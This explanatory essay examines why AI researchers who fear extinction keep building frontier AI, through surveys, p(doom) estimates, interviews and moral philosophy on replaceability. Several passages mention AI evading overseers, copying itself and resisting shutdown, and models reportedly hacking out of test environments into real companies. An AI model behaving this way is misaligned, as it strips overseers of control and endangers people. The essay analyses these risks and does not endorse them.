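# Why AI researchers who think AI could cause human extinction still build it

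## What AI builders say about extinction, and how their reasons are known

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the work of building their successors. A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, do most of that work. People in the field call them labs. Many of their researchers think the systems they are building could lead to human extinction, and some put the chance at 10% or higher. These researchers keep building for reasons that vary from person to person and that outsiders only partly know.

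In September 2026, responding to the public resignation of their colleague Jacob Coxon, two current Anthropic researchers stated under their own names the belief that AI could cause human extinction. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science work, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and estimated the chance at above 10% within the next decade. He added that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and is not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads its Cognitive Oversight team and was posting in a personal capacity, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, reported both posts. The Peak's *The AI apocalypse warnings are getting louder* also quotes Marks as saying that developers believe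 their technology could cause human extinction "(or similarly bad outcomes)", a phrase that could include many outcomes other than extinction.

They mostly fear a system that nobody has built yet: superintelligence, or AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers intend, and Marks thinks that researchers so far have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". Poor alignment in a chatbot leads to bad answers, but a badly aligned superintelligence could evade its overseers, copy itself, resist shutdown and attack infrastructure, and there might be no second try. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* covers both deliberate misuse by people and loss of control, and cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report for the view that present systems could not bring about loss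 of control. Marks pointed to models from several developers that had recently hacked their way out of test environments and into real companies without being asked to.

Much of the worry about timing concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI, the new system does the next round, and the cycle may run faster than people can follow. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote the same month that racing towards this point is risky and that he favours slowing down through voluntary steps and rules that bind every company. Little more than a week earlier, according to Nolan, OpenAI had begun training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one.

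### Estimates that measure different things

P(doom) is a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The best-known estimates appear to nearly agree. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* listed Hubinger's alongside those of Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel-winning pioneer of the field (10% to 20%), Elon Musk, whose company xAI builds frontier models (up to 20%), and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive (25%).

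These people were answering different questions. Hinton's range is for human extinction. Amodei was giving the odds that things go "really, really badly", which leaves room for a collapse or a lasting tyranny with billions of survivors. Musk's figure comes with no defined outcome, and of the four only Hubinger named a period. Extinction within ten years is one way for extinction to happen at some point, and extinction at some point is one way for things to go very badly, so for any one person

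P(extinction within ten years) ≤ P(extinction ever) ≤ P(very bad outcome ever).

Someone who puts 25% on the widest of these questions could put anything from 0 to 25% on the narrowest. Hubinger's "more than 10%" is for a question at the narrow end, so his figure for the broader ones would be at least that high. He may well be more worried than Amodei, despite the smaller number, but the published figures aren't enough to tell.

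Some statements also carry conditions. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in September 2026, wrote that if people build superintelligence "without more robust alignment", he expects them to lose control of it permanently, and that most people could then die. To turn this into a p(doom), one would also have to estimate how likely people are to build superintelligence before alignment improves. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, spoke in 2023 of a "twenty percent probability that it turns out catastrophic", a remark that doesn't specify the outcome or the date. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites it as a sign of broad concern.

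A "catastrophic" outcome can fall far short of extinction. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 international experts on 24 AI risks in late 2025. With business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 a more than 10% probability of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. The study's examples of a catastrophe were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, and a bad enough cyberattack could cause losses that large without killing anyone. These estimates are therefore not necessarily grimmer than what Hinton has said about extinction.

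Nobody has a method for arriving at these numbers. Hinton told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities "is really just making a wild guess". The guesses range from 99.99%, by the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, to that of Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs, who thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. According to Axios, 10% can simply be a way for people inside a lab to express enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, whereas almost nobody would board a plane with a 10% chance of crashing. Both points seem right, but a gut feeling of one in ten is still a belief, and a person who holds it and works on the next model should explain why.

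### What surveys of researchers found

The best-known surveys come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) reports two rounds. In 2022, AI Impacts wrote to a random half of the researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 738 took part. In 2023, it included six venues and offered $50 for a survey that typically took 15 minutes. It received 2,778 responses, from 15% of the people it reached.

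Every participant was asked how good or bad "high-level machine intelligence" will be for humanity in the long run, assuming that it will exist at some point. The term means machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Participants divided 100% probability among five outcomes, the worst of which was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". In 2023 the median for that outcome was 5% and the mean was 9%, and 38% of participants gave it at least 10%. In 2022 the median was also 5%, but the mean was 14%, and 48% gave it at least 10%.

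Each participant then received one of three more direct questions. The plainest was about the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered it in 2023 gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, as restated in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is much higher than the median because a minority gave very high answers. The median was also 5% for the version that added "within the next 100 years", and 10% for the version limited to extinction or disempowerment caused by human inability to control advanced AI.

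That last result is odd because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could end humanity, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. Because Grace and colleagues assigned the questions at random, the gap probably reflects wording more than any difference between the groups. They also cite an experiment in which college graduates gave estimates of AI extinction risk nearly a million times lower when they first saw the odds of other rare events. Whether AI researchers would shift in the same way is unknown. The survey is decent evidence that a large share of AI researchers take the possibility of extinction seriously, but poor evidence for any particular percentage.

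The answers also do not separate literal extinction from severe disempowerment, as Katja Grace, who led the surveys, concedes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods. She adds that some evidence suggests participants put only a small part of their estimate on extinction itself.

These figures are now three years old, and nothing newer from the series has replaced them. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024, but in October 2025 it still listed the results as "coming soon". In November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), which put the same question to 241 language models, still used the 2023 answers as its human comparison. Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, the date by which participants saw a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 to 2047, but the median for an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5%, the same as in 2016.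 AI's progress since then may therefore not have made researchers more alarmed, though it could have.

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports less alarm among researchers. In the summer of 2024, the team at University College London surveyed researchers who had recently written AI preprints, and analysed 4,260 responses. When asked the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?", only 3% named existential risk. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 11%, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs. Most respondents (87%) thought AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, and 9% thought the risks are greater. O'Donovan and colleagues also criticise the AI Impacts surveys for treating researchers as forecasters with privileged knowledge, and note that the organisation behind them focuses on existential risk.

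AI Impacts answers the charge of bias by pointing out that its invitation did not mention risk, that 95% of those who started the 2023 survey finished it, and that participants who had barely thought about the subject gave the same 5% median as everyone else. It also puts the London team's response rate at 4%, while O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%. The higher figure matches the number of people who opened the questionnaire, whereas AI Impacts seems to have counted only the responses included in the analysis.

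The two results are more compatible than the dispute suggests, because a researcher can think that AI has a 5% chance of ending humanity some day and still worry most about fraud next year. The 3% figure is therefore weak evidence of how likely the other 97% think extinction is. A further 4% of the London respondents named alignment and control, which Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, counts as a related worry.

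Many researchers rate the risk as very low. About 42% of the 2023 AI Impacts participants put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 5%. Grace and colleagues also cite a 2022 exercise in which AI experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while superforecasters, people with strong records at predicting world events, put it at 0.38%. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts. Of these, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that people generally overstate such risks. Field defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI better at scientific research than the best human scientists, and 42% agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about.

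Field found two clusters of belief. People who see AI as a controllable tool tend to think someone can always switch it off, and they want AGI sooner. People who see it as a potentially uncontrollable agent expect advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves. The first group knew less about safety research, which Field suggests may explain some of their scepticism. The correlations are modest, and the causation could run the other way, since people who find a danger implausible have little reason to read about it. People who think the danger is remote need no special reason to keep working on AI, so the question is why the others do.

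The surveys also reached few of the people building frontier AI. Only 16% of Field's sample, about 18 people, worked in industry. In the London survey, 77% worked in universities or research organisations, and the remaining 23% includes government as well as companies. In the 2023 AI Impacts round, the share of people working in industry was only 61% as high among a sample of respondents as among non-respondents. Staff at frontier labs can make up only part of these industry shares, and nobody seems to have published how large a part.

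Marks's claim that senior people at AI companies are more worried rests on one insider's impression. Grace and colleagues checked whether senior researchers were more worried and found little difference. Among those with at least 1,000 citations, 59% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more, compared with 58% of all participants. Among those with 20 or more years in their field, the share was 48%. This doesn't refute Marks, because citations measure standing in a research field and he was talking about rank within the companies, where senior people may see systems and plans that academics do not.

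In a July 2026 letter, more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs called for tools to deliberately slow the automation of AI development. The letter is the closest thing to a count of lab employees who fear extinction, but a signature doesn't show how likely the signer thinks extinction is, and many people who don't fear it could have signed.

Polls of people already interested in the subject are even less helpful. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* surveyed the audience at a Harvard event, whose median answer was in the 40% to 60% band before the speakers began. A commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* objected that its organisers had invited people partly because they already shared a set of ideas about AI takeover. There may be a similar selection effect within the labs. People often join alignment teams because they are worried, so Hubinger's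 "we" could describe his own colleagues better than the whole company.

### How anyone knows why they stay

The survey teams all asked about risk, but none seems to have asked people who fear extinction why they keep building AI. Field came close by asking when humanity should build AGI, with answers ranging from "never" to "as fast as possible". Grace and colleagues asked what pace of progress would make participants most optimistic about humanity's future, and 35% chose slower progress, 27% the current speed and 39% faster progress. In the same survey, 64% gave some chance to both an extremely good outcome and an extremely bad one. Hope of an enormous benefit may be one reason for building AI, but these answers only hint at it, because someone can want AI to exist without choosing to build it.

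One survey is aimed directly at lab employees. AIWI, a nonprofit that works on protections for AI employees, designed it with Coventry University and opened it to staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. AIWI has promised a report. The questions cover awareness of concerns, barriers to speaking up, how companies evaluate concerns and which channels exist for disclosing them, so the report would reveal more about why employees don't raise concerns than about why they keep working at the labs.

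The remaining evidence is what people say, in public and in private. Anyone can check the wording of a public statement and hold the speaker to it, but the speakers have employers and reputations to think about. Axios reports that many readers took Hubinger's post for either a communications blunder or deliberate fear marketing ahead of a stock listing. Public statements also often explain the behavior of companies rather than the choices of individual researchers. Marks wrote that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and because they fear "less responsible" competitors, but this doesn't explain why a researcher who could resign stays.

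The best evidence of what researchers say in private comes from Jasmine Sun, a writer who covers Silicon Valley culture. She described her interviews on a 2026 podcast from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. Sun spoke with researchers at frontier labs for an hour each, off the record, about their broad views on AI and how optimistic they were. Some were friends, some acquaintances and some strangers. She usually asked what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old with average grades, and almost everyone, whatever their politics, admitted to having no idea. Most expected AI to displace a great many jobs within a few years, and Sun says that a 10% chance of killing everybody is also "not an uncommon belief" among lab researchers. She says she probably wouldn't build such a thing herself, so she asked them why they did and whether it felt dissonant.

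The more common answer was that AI is worth the risk because it could bring an end to disease, very long lives, cheap goods and freedom from drudgery. Sun thinks this vision sincerely inspires many of those who hold it. She also found a widespread techno-determinism, the belief that somebody will build superintelligence whatever any one person does. People who believe this reason that if Anthropic dropped out, OpenAI, xAI and Google would carry on. That easily leads to the thought that they might as well take part and make the product safer, and then that they might as well secure some equity before the disruption arrives. Sun found the interest in equity more troubling, because most people can't protect themselves that way.

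Fewer people voiced what Sun calls "successionist-lite" views. Successionism is the view that AI replacing humanity would be acceptable or even good. One man at a conference workshop told her he worried less about what would happen to humans than about "the monkeys" still being in charge. Sun heard these remarks in casual conversation with influential people in AI, apparently outside the hour-long interviews, and she doesn't think the view is common in the labs.

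On the podcast, Sun did not say how many interviews she did or how many people gave each answer, so "more common" is her impression. Her sample began with friends and acquaintances, so it will lean towards a particular social circle. Nobody else can check the anonymous conversations, but a researcher is more likely to mention money to a friend off the record than in a post that an employer will read. Sun grants that some of the talk is hyperbole, and that the "permanent underclass" young workers say they want to escape is partly an edgy joke, but she has watched people change jobs over it.

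*Given Extinction Worries, Why Don't AI Researchers Quit?*, an earlier blog post for lay readers, lists seven reasons. Its author had noticed that outsiders who couldn't understand why researchers warn of extinction and carry on were turning to "borderline conspiratorial thinking" about their motives. Some researchers think that their own work carries no risk, or that AGI is far enough away for them to continue for now. Some believe that AGI is inevitable and more likely to go well if they personally take part. Others judge that the benefits would outweigh even the risk of extinction, or that advancing AI lowers the total risk of global catastrophe because it helps against other dangers. The last two reasons are a commitment to science for its own sake and the belief that AGI is worth having even if it does cause human extinction. The author says that the aim is neither to defend nor to criticise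 these researchers. The list comes from following the debate, without interviews or counts, so it shows which reasons people give but not how many people hold each.

Sun's findings and the list in the older blog post both include inevitability, influence from inside, the benefits of AI and successionism. Because the two were compiled so differently, the overlap gives some confidence that people in the field do hold these reasons. Money is prominent in Sun's conversations but missing from the blog post. The idea that AGI is comfortably far off appears only in the blog post, and it would be hard to reconcile with Hubinger's ten-year horizon.

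The table below adds a reason from Marks, the fear of less responsible rivals, and sorts the reasons into justifications and motives. A justification is a claim that building AI is right, which can be true or false. A motive is whatever draws a person to the work, and it may explain their choice without defending it. One person can have both. For example, someone may see the hope of curing all disease as an argument for building AI and also enjoy the work because of that hope.

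| Reason for continuing | Kind | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Someone else will build it anyway | Justification | One person's departure changes little |
| A careful person inside can make AI safer | Justification | Insiders influence what labs do |
| Less responsible rivals would lead instead | Justification | One's own side really is more careful |
| The benefits outweigh the risk | Justification | Cures, wealth and protection from other disasters are large and likely enough |
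| There is still time | Justification | Dangerous systems are far off |
| My own research is harmless | Justification | The work does little to bring dangerous systems closer |
| AI would be a worthy successor to humanity | Justification | Successionism, apparently a minority view in the labs |
| Science for its own sake | Mostly motive | Attachment to discovery |
| An inspiring mission | Motive | The appeal of helping to bring about a much better world |
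| A financial stake | Motive | Wanting security if AI takes most jobs |

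## "If I don't build it, someone else will"

People who give this reason often treat two separate claims as one. Replaceability is the claim that if one person declines a job, someone else will do much the same work. Inevitability is the claim that someone will build superintelligence whatever anyone does. Either could be true without the other. Even if a lab could fill any engineer's post within weeks, a treaty could still stop every lab. Or a lab might never find anyone as good as its best researcher, and a rival might still build superintelligence a year later.

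The two claims also excuse different things. Someone who is replaceable achieves little by resigning, but could still achieve something by campaigning for a law that binds every company. That position is consistent, and many of the lab employees who asked in July 2026 for tools to slow the automation of AI development may hold it. But if superintelligence is inevitable, campaigning for such a law is futile too.

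Hinton gave the best-known version of this argument when he left Google, telling the New York Times that he consoles himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have" (quoted in Fortune, 2023). He was thinking mostly of misuse by bad actors, and by calling it an excuse he half concedes that it isn't a defence. He was also talking about making discoveries, not taking a job at a company. A commenter on the forum thread *Geoff Hinton Quits Google* replied that Hinton is one of the few people who can't say this. Other people would probably have found the same methods eventually, but perhaps years later, so whether the commenter is right depends on whether the delay would have mattered.

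Musk's reason for joining the race is closer to pure inevitability. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes him saying in June 2025 that he had dragged his feet on AI until he realised that "it's happening whether I do it or not". He said he would rather be a participant than a spectator. The argument that someone else would have taken his place hardly applies, because he founded a new lab and so added a competitor to a race he considered unstoppable.

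Amodei published an essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, in January 2026. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity* (Kahn, 2026) recommends it more for its remedies than its warnings. The remedies don't include stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, which Amodei considers "fundamentally untenable". He argues that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that such systems almost emerge by themselves from enough data and computing power, and that authoritarian countries would carry on if democratic ones stopped.

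The researchers Jasmine Sun interviewed often believed that technology follows a preset path. Sun doubts this, and on the 80,000 Hours podcast she offered historical evidence against it. DeepMind, arguably the first serious AGI lab, was running out of money in its early days because venture capitalists saw no business plan. Luke Nosek of the investment firm Founders Fund then invested millions of dollars because he believed AGI was possible, though his colleague Peter Thiel and others thought the bet was crazy. Sun also mentions the internet, whose designers chose open protocols because they believed networks should connect across borders. Both stories are decent evidence that individuals affect when a technology arrives and what form it takes. They are weaker evidence against inevitability, since DeepMind might have found another backer, or another lab might have done the work later. Even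 so, a delay could be valuable, since someone who thinks superintelligence will come eventually can still want ten more years of alignment research first.

### What one departure changes

How much a resignation slows a lab depends on three quantities. Let s be the person's share of the lab's progress, r the chance that the lab finds a replacement, and q the replacement's productivity relative to the person who left. On average, the lab loses this fraction of its speed:

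s × (1 − r × q)

The product r × q is the fraction of the lost work that the lab can expect to get back. If a replacement is certain to come and just as good, r × q equals 1 and the departure changes nothing. The invented numbers below show how much the effect of a departure depends on who leaves. The junior engineer is one of 2,000 people who contribute equally.

| Who leaves | s | r | q | Slowdown | Progress lost per year |
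|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior engineer | 0.05% | 0.95 | 0.95 | about 0.005% | about 26 minutes' worth |
| Rare senior researcher | 2% | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.4% | about 5 days' worth |

The lab loses nearly 290 times as much when the senior researcher leaves as when the engineer does. A factor of 40 comes from the researcher's larger share of the work, and the remaining factor of about 7 from the difficulty of finding a good substitute. The claim that leaving makes no difference is therefore nearly right for the engineer but badly wrong for the researcher. Sun notes that labs offer some people packages of $100 million, so they presumably don't consider those people easy to replace.

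The formula doesn't account for where the replacement would otherwise have worked. If she comes from a rival lab, that lab now has a vacancy too, and the chain of hiring continues until it reaches someone outside frontier AI or a post stays empty. If the chain ends with a physicist who would have worked on batteries, the field stays the same size and the world loses some battery research. If it ends with a university safety researcher, the result may be worse than if nobody had resigned. The leaver's next job also matters, since a researcher who moves from OpenAI to Google DeepMind slows one lab and speeds up another.

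Slowing one lab also doesn't necessarily delay superintelligence. If a rival is only a week behind, the leader's loss of five days a year may barely change the date. The formula measures only speed, so it leaves out anything the person does to make the lab's systems safer or more dangerous, and any effect the resignation has on colleagues and the public.

Even twenty-six minutes could matter. In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) counts ignoring tiny chances when the stakes are very large among his "mistakes in moral mathematics." If each of the many components in a nuclear reactor had a one-in-a-million chance of failing catastrophically on any given day, and engineers ignored all risks of that size, a catastrophe would follow fairly soon. Parfit makes the same point about voting. A voter in a close American state might have one chance in a hundred million of deciding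 a presidential election, but with 200 million Americans affected, that can be enough to justify the trouble of voting.

If an engineer's career raised the chance of extinction by one in a hundred million, the expected number of deaths among the eight billion people now alive would be about 80. Nobody can measure an effect that small, and for some jobs nobody can be sure whether the effect is good or bad. Still, someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% can't dismiss their own part merely because it is small.

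### George's job and the bean bandits

Philosophers debated this excuse long before anyone applied it to AI. Bernard Williams gave the standard example in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), which he wrote with J. J. C. Smart. In the example, George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His health is poor, he has small children, and the strain of his wife having to support them is hurting the family. An older chemist can get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare. George says he opposes such weapons. The older chemist isn't keen on them either, but he points out that if George refuses, the job will go to another chemist who has no such scruples and would probably pursue the research with more zeal.

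In the formula, r is 1 and q is greater than 1, so the slowdown is negative, meaning that George's refusal would speed up the weapons research. Williams thinks that a utilitarian, who judges acts by their consequences for everyone's welfare, must find it obvious that George should take the job. Williams himself doesn't find it obvious, and he thinks this reasoning leaves out the idea that people are responsible for their own actions in a way that they aren't for anyone else's. He calls the opposing doctrine negative responsibility. It holds that if I know something worse will happen unless I act, I am as responsible for the worse result as if I had caused it myself.

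His second example shows what he finds wrong with this. A captain in a small South American town is about to have twenty captives shot. He offers to free the rest if a visitor, Jim, kills one of them. If Jim refuses, a soldier called Pedro will shoot all twenty. Williams accepts that the deaths would in some sense be an outcome of Jim's refusal. But Jim would not have made Pedro shoot, and a captain who told him "you leave me with no alternative" would be lying. Similarly, an AI company that explains its own building by pointing to rivals can count their plans as a reason, but it still chooses whether to build.

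Williams admits that his examples give their characters artificially few options. George is close to destitute, while a frontier AI researcher usually isn't. Most readers sympathise with George's need for money, which a researcher who could earn a good living elsewhere doesn't share.

Jonathan Glover took the consequentialist side in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). According to *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of Pomona College lecture notes on the essay, he holds that an action isn't wrong if it really makes no difference. This would go a long way toward excusing a weapons scientist whose work someone else would do anyway. Glover recognizes that the same reasoning could excuse working as a hired killer or running a gas chamber, since someone will always be willing to do it. He answers that "someone else will do it" justifies less than people think, because it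 covers only the work itself, not the side effects of taking or refusing the job.

Some of these side effects also apply to AI. The person who refuses a job can look for more useful work, while whoever takes the post instead might not have done anything useful otherwise. Taking the job makes the field a little more respectable to colleagues who know and trust the person, and refusing it on principle can make it less so. Refusing also leaves the person free to criticise the work without looking like a hypocrite, whereas the disappointed applicants would only have complained about the shortage of jobs. A calculation of lost engineering hours would not include such effects. When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, his public resignation led two colleagues to state their fears of extinction under their own names.

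Glover concedes that side effects won't always be enough reason to refuse a job. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects may still do better by taking it. Williams similarly argues that whether other people follow an example depends on how public the act is and who performs it, and that George is too obscure to set one. By this standard, the excuse is weakest for famous AI researchers, who are also the hardest to replace.

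"What if everyone did that?" is a weaker objection than it seems. Glover follows the philosopher David Lyons, who argued that anyone asking the question must describe the act fully. The scientist proposes that qualified people accept chemical weapons jobs when someone equally qualified would otherwise take them, not that all scientists work on such weapons. If everyone followed his rule, the outcome would be the same as before. If he isn't allowed to mention what others would do, the test can favor disastrous choices, such as disarming alone in the face of an armed enemy.

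Glover is equally doubtful about refusing just to avoid taking part in something bad. He calls this the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the writer's declaration that the lie may come into the world, but not through him. Glover admires people who live like this but thinks they can still be wrong, because other people may be harmed as a result. If George's refusal hastens the weapons, it is hard to see why his conscience should outweigh the victims. I don't think a better estimate of r or q would settle Glover's disagreement with Williams. The estimate would still matter for most AI researchers, because their situation is rarely as clear as George's.

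Glover also separates "I make no difference" from "I make too small a difference to matter". To illustrate the second, he imagines a hundred hungry bandits who raid a village of a hundred people, each stealing one villager's lunch of a hundred beans. The next week, their consciences trouble them, so each bandit takes a single bean from every plate. No bandit noticeably harms any villager, but the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the total harm. The example applies to the thousands of people who each contribute a little to a frontier model. It doesn't refute the claim that someone else would have done the same work, because a bandit who would have been replaced could still say that the village would have lost the same number of beans.

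### Why the excuse can't cover everyone

Parfit comes closer to answering that bandit. Two gunmen shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him, so neither gunman made a difference given what the other did. If we judge each shot only by its own effects, neither gunman did wrong, which Parfit calls absurd. He concludes that an act that harms nobody by itself can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. The people responsible are the smallest group whose members would have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently. Specifying the smallest group excludes bystanders such as Fred Astaire, Parfit's example.

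If a large lab caused a catastrophe, this account would fit its staff well, even if the lab could have managed without any one of them. It fits less well when one person takes a job that someone else would have taken, because both gunmen fired, whereas the would-be replacement did nothing. But Parfit also says that people who have done the best they could alone should ask whether they belong to a group that could have done better together, and whether they could have persuaded it to. This does apply to the researcher, so showing that resigning alone is futile answers only part of the question.

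The arithmetic also changes for groups, because r falls as more people leave. If 1,000 people leave the lab with 2,000 equal contributors and only 200 suitable people are available to replace them, r is at most 0.2. With q still at 0.95, the lab loses about 40% of its speed. Adding up 1,000 separate estimates for the junior engineer would give about 5%, which is too low by a factor of eight, even though each engineer could correctly say "they would replace me". How many suitable replacements frontier labs could find is an empirical question, but the supply is limited.

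*Making Sense of the Death Race* describes the same trap from the position of an OpenAI researcher who sees the danger. If OpenAI would destroy the world without this researcher, and Google would do so without OpenAI, then staying does the world little extra harm and brings a large salary. Everyone who reasons this way helps bring about the result they all fear. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* treats this as only part of the explanation, and warns that such neat explanations based on incentives often oversimplify people.

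### How inevitability can make itself true

Unlike weather forecasters, who don't affect the weather, people who predict that someone will build superintelligence are often building it themselves. Parfit describes a coordination problem that shows how this can go wrong. Suppose two labs must each choose whether to build or stop. Both think it best if both stop, second best if both build, and worst if only one stops, because the other would then be the only one building. If these outcomes score 10, 4 and 0, and p is the chance that the other lab stops, then stopping has an expected score of 10p and building has one of 4(1 − p). Stopping is therefore better only if p is above 4/14, or about 29%.

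If two labs each see a 20% chance that the other will stop, both will build. Each will see its forecast confirmed, and both will miss the outcome they preferred, in which neither builds. If each had put the chance at 40%, both would have stopped, and that forecast would have seemed just as accurate.

More competitors make this harder. If a lab has four rivals and each independently has a 70% chance of stopping, the chance that all four stop is only 24%. A lab might also prefer to build alone while everyone else stops. Trust is then not enough, because each lab would have a reason to cheat. Amodei's complaint that nobody has a meaningful way to enforce a halt is strongest in that case. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* agrees with much of this argument. It describes worried developers as stuck in a collective action problem and estimates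 that a pause by the United States alone might gain only around six months. It treats superintelligence as hard to stop but not inevitable, and concludes that a halt must cover every relevant company and government, with inspectors tracking the specialised chips that large training runs need.

Influential people can make restraint less likely by saying that AI development is inevitable. When the head of a leading lab writes that stopping is untenable, rival labs have less reason to expect restraint, and governments have less reason to attempt an agreement. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Zvi Mowshowitz criticises Amodei for saying flatly that others will go ahead regardless and for ruling out trying to do much about it. He adds that readers should already have expected Anthropic to keep racing, in which case Amodei's essay may have changed few minds. The belief that others will go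 ahead could also be true even if stating it helps make it so, because one lab's optimism would change nothing if enough other builders are determined.

Experiments offer some indirect evidence about how the excuse spreads. In *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (2017), a working paper, the economists Björn Bartling and Yagiz Özdemir tested whether people act more selfishly when someone else would otherwise do the selfish thing. Participants did, but only when no social norm condemned the act. In the published version, Bartling and Özdemir (2023) say only that the data are consistent with the possibility that a clear norm limits the excuse. Danzer and Holzmann found in a study of consumers that such excuses changed people's beliefs about how common and how socially acceptable selfish behaviour is, and made it feel less immoral. Those effects would encourage further use of the excuse.

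Holzmann (2026) tested how a sense of being replaceable affects support for a rule that binds everyone. Participants voted on a carbon price after learning that another consumer could take up whatever they gave up. This information lowered support by five percentage points when the revenue was to go into the general state budget, but not under the two other ways of using it. The drop is unexpected because people who consider individual restraint futile have more reason to want a common rule. Consumers in an experiment differ greatly from AI researchers with careers at stake, so this is only a hint that a sense of being replaceable can lead to fatalism.

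Glover thinks that if everyone started reasoning like his weapons scientist, sensible people would notice the damage and adjust. He also thinks a person may keep a justified exception private as long as such exceptions are rare. In AI, such exceptions are not rare or private. Sun heard the argument often enough to call the belief behind it widespread.

### Replaceable in skill but not in values

Many people who call themselves replaceable also believe that they make AI safer by staying, but these beliefs are hard to reconcile. If a lab can replace someone so easily that their departure wouldn't slow it, it can presumably replace their contribution to safety too. Parfit gives a similar case. Suppose you can save either one person's life or another's arm, and someone else will certainly save the life if you don't. You should save the arm, because the life would be saved anyway. Likewise, researchers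 who discount the harm of their work because someone else would do it can't claim full credit for safety work that someone else would also do.

The older chemist has already given George a good reply, which is that someone can be replaceable in skill but not in values. Two people can write equally good code and still differ in what they care about. One might report a worrying test result that the other would ignore, or refuse an order that the other would carry out. Both have a q of 1 in the formula, which doesn't include this difference.

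This reply depends on who the replacement would be. George knows that his rival is a zealot. If most applicants to an alignment team are worried about extinction, a member of that team has less reason to expect a zealot, because the successor may well have the same fears. The reply works better in a team where few people share the concern, though a worried person there may also have less support. It also requires a job with some room for judgement, which a junior engineer working to someone else's specification may not have.

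George would also improve matters by doing the weapons research with less zeal than his rival, an advantage that AI researchers seldom claim. Glover imagines a scientist who takes such a job intending to work as slowly as he can without getting fired, but doubts that anyone can keep up that much deception without it spreading to the rest of their life. Most frontier researchers work very hard, and those who advance capabilities as fast as their feared replacements would lack George's advantage. To justify staying, they would have to name something else they do differently.

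## Making AI safer from inside a leading lab

Worried researchers who stay usually say they think they can get a lab to build AI more safely than it otherwise would. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, made this case when he left the grant-maker Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in November 2025. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, Going to Anthropic* (2025), he gives a double-digit probability that the technology Anthropic and its competitors are building will wipe out humanity's future. He adds that no private company should be able to impose such a risk, and that nobody has an adequate plan for building superintelligence. He still took the job, helping to design the character of Anthropic's AI model, Claude, because he thought it might be the most useful thing he could do.

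### What a frontier lab can do that others can't

One argument for working at a leading lab is that it gives safety researchers access to the most capable models. Some dangerous behaviour may appear only in those models, so people who study weaker ones could miss it. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and joined Anthropic in 2025, told Wiblin of 80,000 Hours in July 2025 that safety work used to be mostly theorising but now offers plenty of concrete projects. For example, researchers can deliberately train a model to deceive and then check whether their methods catch it. A company with popular models also learns how they behave in ordinary use and can share this evidence with governments and the public.

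Researchers no longer always need a job at a lab to get access to its strongest models. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes how Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators who have the kind of access employees have. They could study the models without helping to build them. But the company decides who gets access, and somebody still has to build the models. Karnofsky believes safety work at outside groups can do as much good as safety work at Anthropic.

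A careful company can also set an example. Amodei gives this as a reason for founding Anthropic, and calls it the "Race to the Top". Rivals can copy the safety methods the company publishes, and responsible practices attract talented people the rivals also want to hire. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of one of these practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says once a few recruits have done this, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

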